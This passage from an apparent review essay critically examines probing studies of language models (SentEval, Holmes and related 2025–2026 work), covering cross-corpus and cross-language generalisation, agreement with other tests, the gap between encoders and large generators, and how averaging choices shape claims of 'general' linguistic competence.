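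### New text and new languages

Someone who knows the English past tense recognises it in a novel, a news report or a text message. SentEval can't show whether a probe can do the same across kinds of text, because its training and test sentences come from the same corpus of books. Holmes likewise trains and tests each probe on parts of one dataset.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, tested probes on corpora the probes had not been trained on. They used 6,049 essays by language learners, from nine corpora in seven languages, each with a level on the Common European Framework, which runs from beginner (A1) to near-native (C2). They trained five kinds of probe on seven models to predict the level, and measured how well the predictions agreed with the official levels using a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance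 agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

The probes averaged 0.587 when training and test essays came from the same mixture of corpora, but 0.379 when the researchers held out a whole corpus for testing, a loss of 35%. A crude baseline that used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length fell from 0.446 to 0.336. The probes' lead over this baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, so most of their advantage did not carry over to unseen corpora. The researchers conclude that the probes had learned features of particular corpora, such as topic and language.

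The study tests a harder kind of transfer than a change from novels to news. Five of the seven languages occur in only one corpus, so holding out that corpus also removes the language from training. Kappa also tends to fall when a test set covers a narrow range of levels, and all but 31 of the 806 Italian essays are at two neighbouring levels. The probed property, the writer's proficiency, is also vaguer than tense. A tense probe might transfer much better, but a suite that never changes the kind of text cannot show whether it would.

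A probe trained on crude grammatical errors can also detect subtler ones. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) damaged copies of 50,000 ordinary English sentences by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five consecutive words. They trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies, then tested it without further training on BLiMP and two other English collections of good and bad sentences, whose errors are much subtler. Across six models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, the probe generally separated good sentences from bad ones better than the models' own probabilities did.

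The English probe also worked to some extent in other languages. With the largest model, it scored a randomly chosen good Swedish sentence above a randomly chosen bad one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for probability. For Japanese, the figures were 70% and 59%. With the smallest model, the probe managed only 57% to 68% across six languages, where chance is 50%. Probability was also still better than the probe at choosing between the two sentences of a Dutch minimal pair with all four models tested. The vectors thus contain information about grammaticality that is not specific to one dataset or language, but a probe using it is far worse than a fluent speaker at telling good sentences from bad.

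### Agreement with other tests

If probes measure competence, their scores should agree with other measures of it and disagree with measures of something else. Waldis and colleagues compared how probing and prompting ranked 40 text generators on 22 BLiMP datasets. The two rankings showed practically no agreement (Kendall's tau was 0.05), which they take as proof that prompting can't replace probing. But most of the prompted scores were below chance, which can happen when a model misreads the instruction or favours one answer option. A ranking based on such scores is a poor measure of competence, so its disagreement with the probe ranking isn't evidence for or against the probes.

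Holmes results agreed more closely with the OpenLLM leaderboard, especially for the reasoning probes. This agreement is also hard to interpret, because larger models do better on both Holmes and most prompted benchmarks. Comparing models of equal size would show whether the results agree for reasons other than size.

Waldis and colleagues treat agreement with OpenLLM as a sign that competence shows in use, and disagreement with prompted BLiMP as a sign that competence differs from use. If both agreement and disagreement support their interpretation, the comparison doesn't test it. Agarwal and colleagues compared tree probes with sentence probabilities, which need no instructions, and found that the probes explained at most about 5% of the differences between models on BLiMP. A defender could again reply that sentence probabilities measure performance rather than competence.

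Wang and colleagues tested whether their probe detects grammaticality by giving it pairs of grammatical sentences in which only one was plausible. A probe that detects grammaticality should do worse on such pairs, and theirs was clearly less accurate than sentence probability. Its scores also correlated only weakly to moderately with probability, at 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP and 0.34 to 0.47 on CoLA. Researchers could similarly test whether a SentEval task measures syntax by checking that its scores respond to changes in structure and stay level when only meaning changes.

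### A small encoder ahead of a very large generator

In Holmes, among models with up to 220 million parameters, five encoders won 52% of their comparisons and six text generators won 21%. On the 20 most common words in the part-of-speech datasets, probes on BERT and RoBERTa were more accurate, and more even across words, than probes on GPT-2. Even Llama-2, a 2023 generator with 70 billion parameters, did not match BERT, which has 110 million. If probe accuracy measures general linguistic competence, these results mean that BERT is more competent with common words such as *the* than Llama-2, which can write an essay.

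Waldis and colleagues assume that the cause is the direction of reading. A generator's vector for a word depends only on that word and the ones before it. *Watch* is a verb in "Watch the door" and a noun in "Watch sales rose", but a generator gives it the same vector in both, so no probe on that vector can classify it correctly both times. The generator's vectors for later words may still fully capture the meaning of both sentences. An encoder's vector for *Watch* reflects the whole sentence, so its probe has an easier task.

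This can't be the full explanation, because *the* has the same part of speech nearly everywhere, whatever follows it. The choice of layer may explain the rest. A generator's last layer is used to predict the next word, so its vector at *the* may describe the likely nouns more than the article. Waldis et al. acknowledge that the last layer gives only a partial picture. He et al. plotted the differences between the vectors of correct and incorrect sentences. In the middle layers, these differences clustered clearly by area of grammar, such as syntax and morphology, but the clusters dissolved in the last layer. The grammaticality probes of Wang et al. also generally worked best in the middle layers. Probing studies of large language models nevertheless usually use the last layer. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), which probes generators after letting them read in both directions,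 used only the last layer, partly so that its results could be compared with earlier work.

Probe training may also have favoured the smaller model. Holmes uses the same learning rate and number of training rounds for every model, but settings that suit BERT's 768-dimensional vectors may not suit the 8,192-dimensional vectors of the largest Llama-2.

To separate these explanations, one experiment could probe every layer of the generator and another could give it bidirectional attention. If either closed the gap, the gap would reflect Holmes's measurement method. Lower competence would be a serious explanation only if the gap remained in both experiments. The published result is already useful to a developer who wants to tag words using frozen last-layer vectors.

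### Averages and profiles

Claims about general competence usually rest on an average score, which depends on how many tasks of each type the suite contains. Waldis and colleagues report how instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, changed winning rates. The table shows three of their models.

| Tuned model | Morphology | Syntax | Semantics | Reasoning | Discourse | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
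| FLAN-UL2 (20 billion) | +41 | +15 | +6 | +11 | −1 | +12 |
| Tülu-2 (13 billion) | +6 | +3 | −13 | +1 | −13 | −4 |
| Tülu-2 (70 billion) | +14 | 0 | −9 | −4 | +1 | −2 |

The overall figures in Holmes match an average in which every dataset counts equally. Syntax then has a weight of 36% and morphology 9%, because Holmes has 75 syntax datasets and 19 morphology datasets. If the five types of linguistic phenomena had equal weights, the larger Tülu-2 would have gained 0.4 points from tuning instead of losing 2. The choice of weights therefore determines whether tuning appears to have raised or lowered the model's "competence", and no theory of language specifies what the weights should be.

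Winning rates can also exaggerate small differences, because when many models have nearly the same score, a tiny change can turn a model's narrow defeats into narrow wins. A study by He and colleagues found that instruction tuning barely changed probe scores at any layer, whereas Holmes shows an average gain of 10 points in morphology. Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters appears in both studies, and in Holmes its chat version lost 8 points in morphology and gained 5 in syntax. The exaggeration may explain only part of the conflict, because the studies also used different tasks.

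The average tau between the model rankings for any two of the five types is 0.55, so two types order about 77% of model pairs the same way on average. A general factor could explain this agreement, but so could model size. Discourse agrees least with the other types, with an average tau of 0.44, and no model came first in all five. An average over SentEval's tasks is even harder to interpret, because it combines a task with 1,000 classes and tasks with two, and some of the tasks correlated negatively with transfer results.

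Defenders of probing can accept all this and give up the word "general". *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* describes linguistic ability as a set of distinct layers rather than one competence. Separate scores suit that view and support claims that a single number cannot. For example, SentEval scores could show that, for sentences from books and at a given layer, a linear probe detects swapped words more accurately from one encoder's vectors than from another's. If the first encoder's score is also well above those of a word-count classifier and an untrained copy of the encoder, that is good reason to think that pre-training made information about word order available.

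Each score in a profile needs these checks separately, and a longer profile is likely to contain more false positives. If a researcher compares two equally good encoders on 208 datasets and tests each difference at the 5% level, about ten of the differences will be significant by chance.
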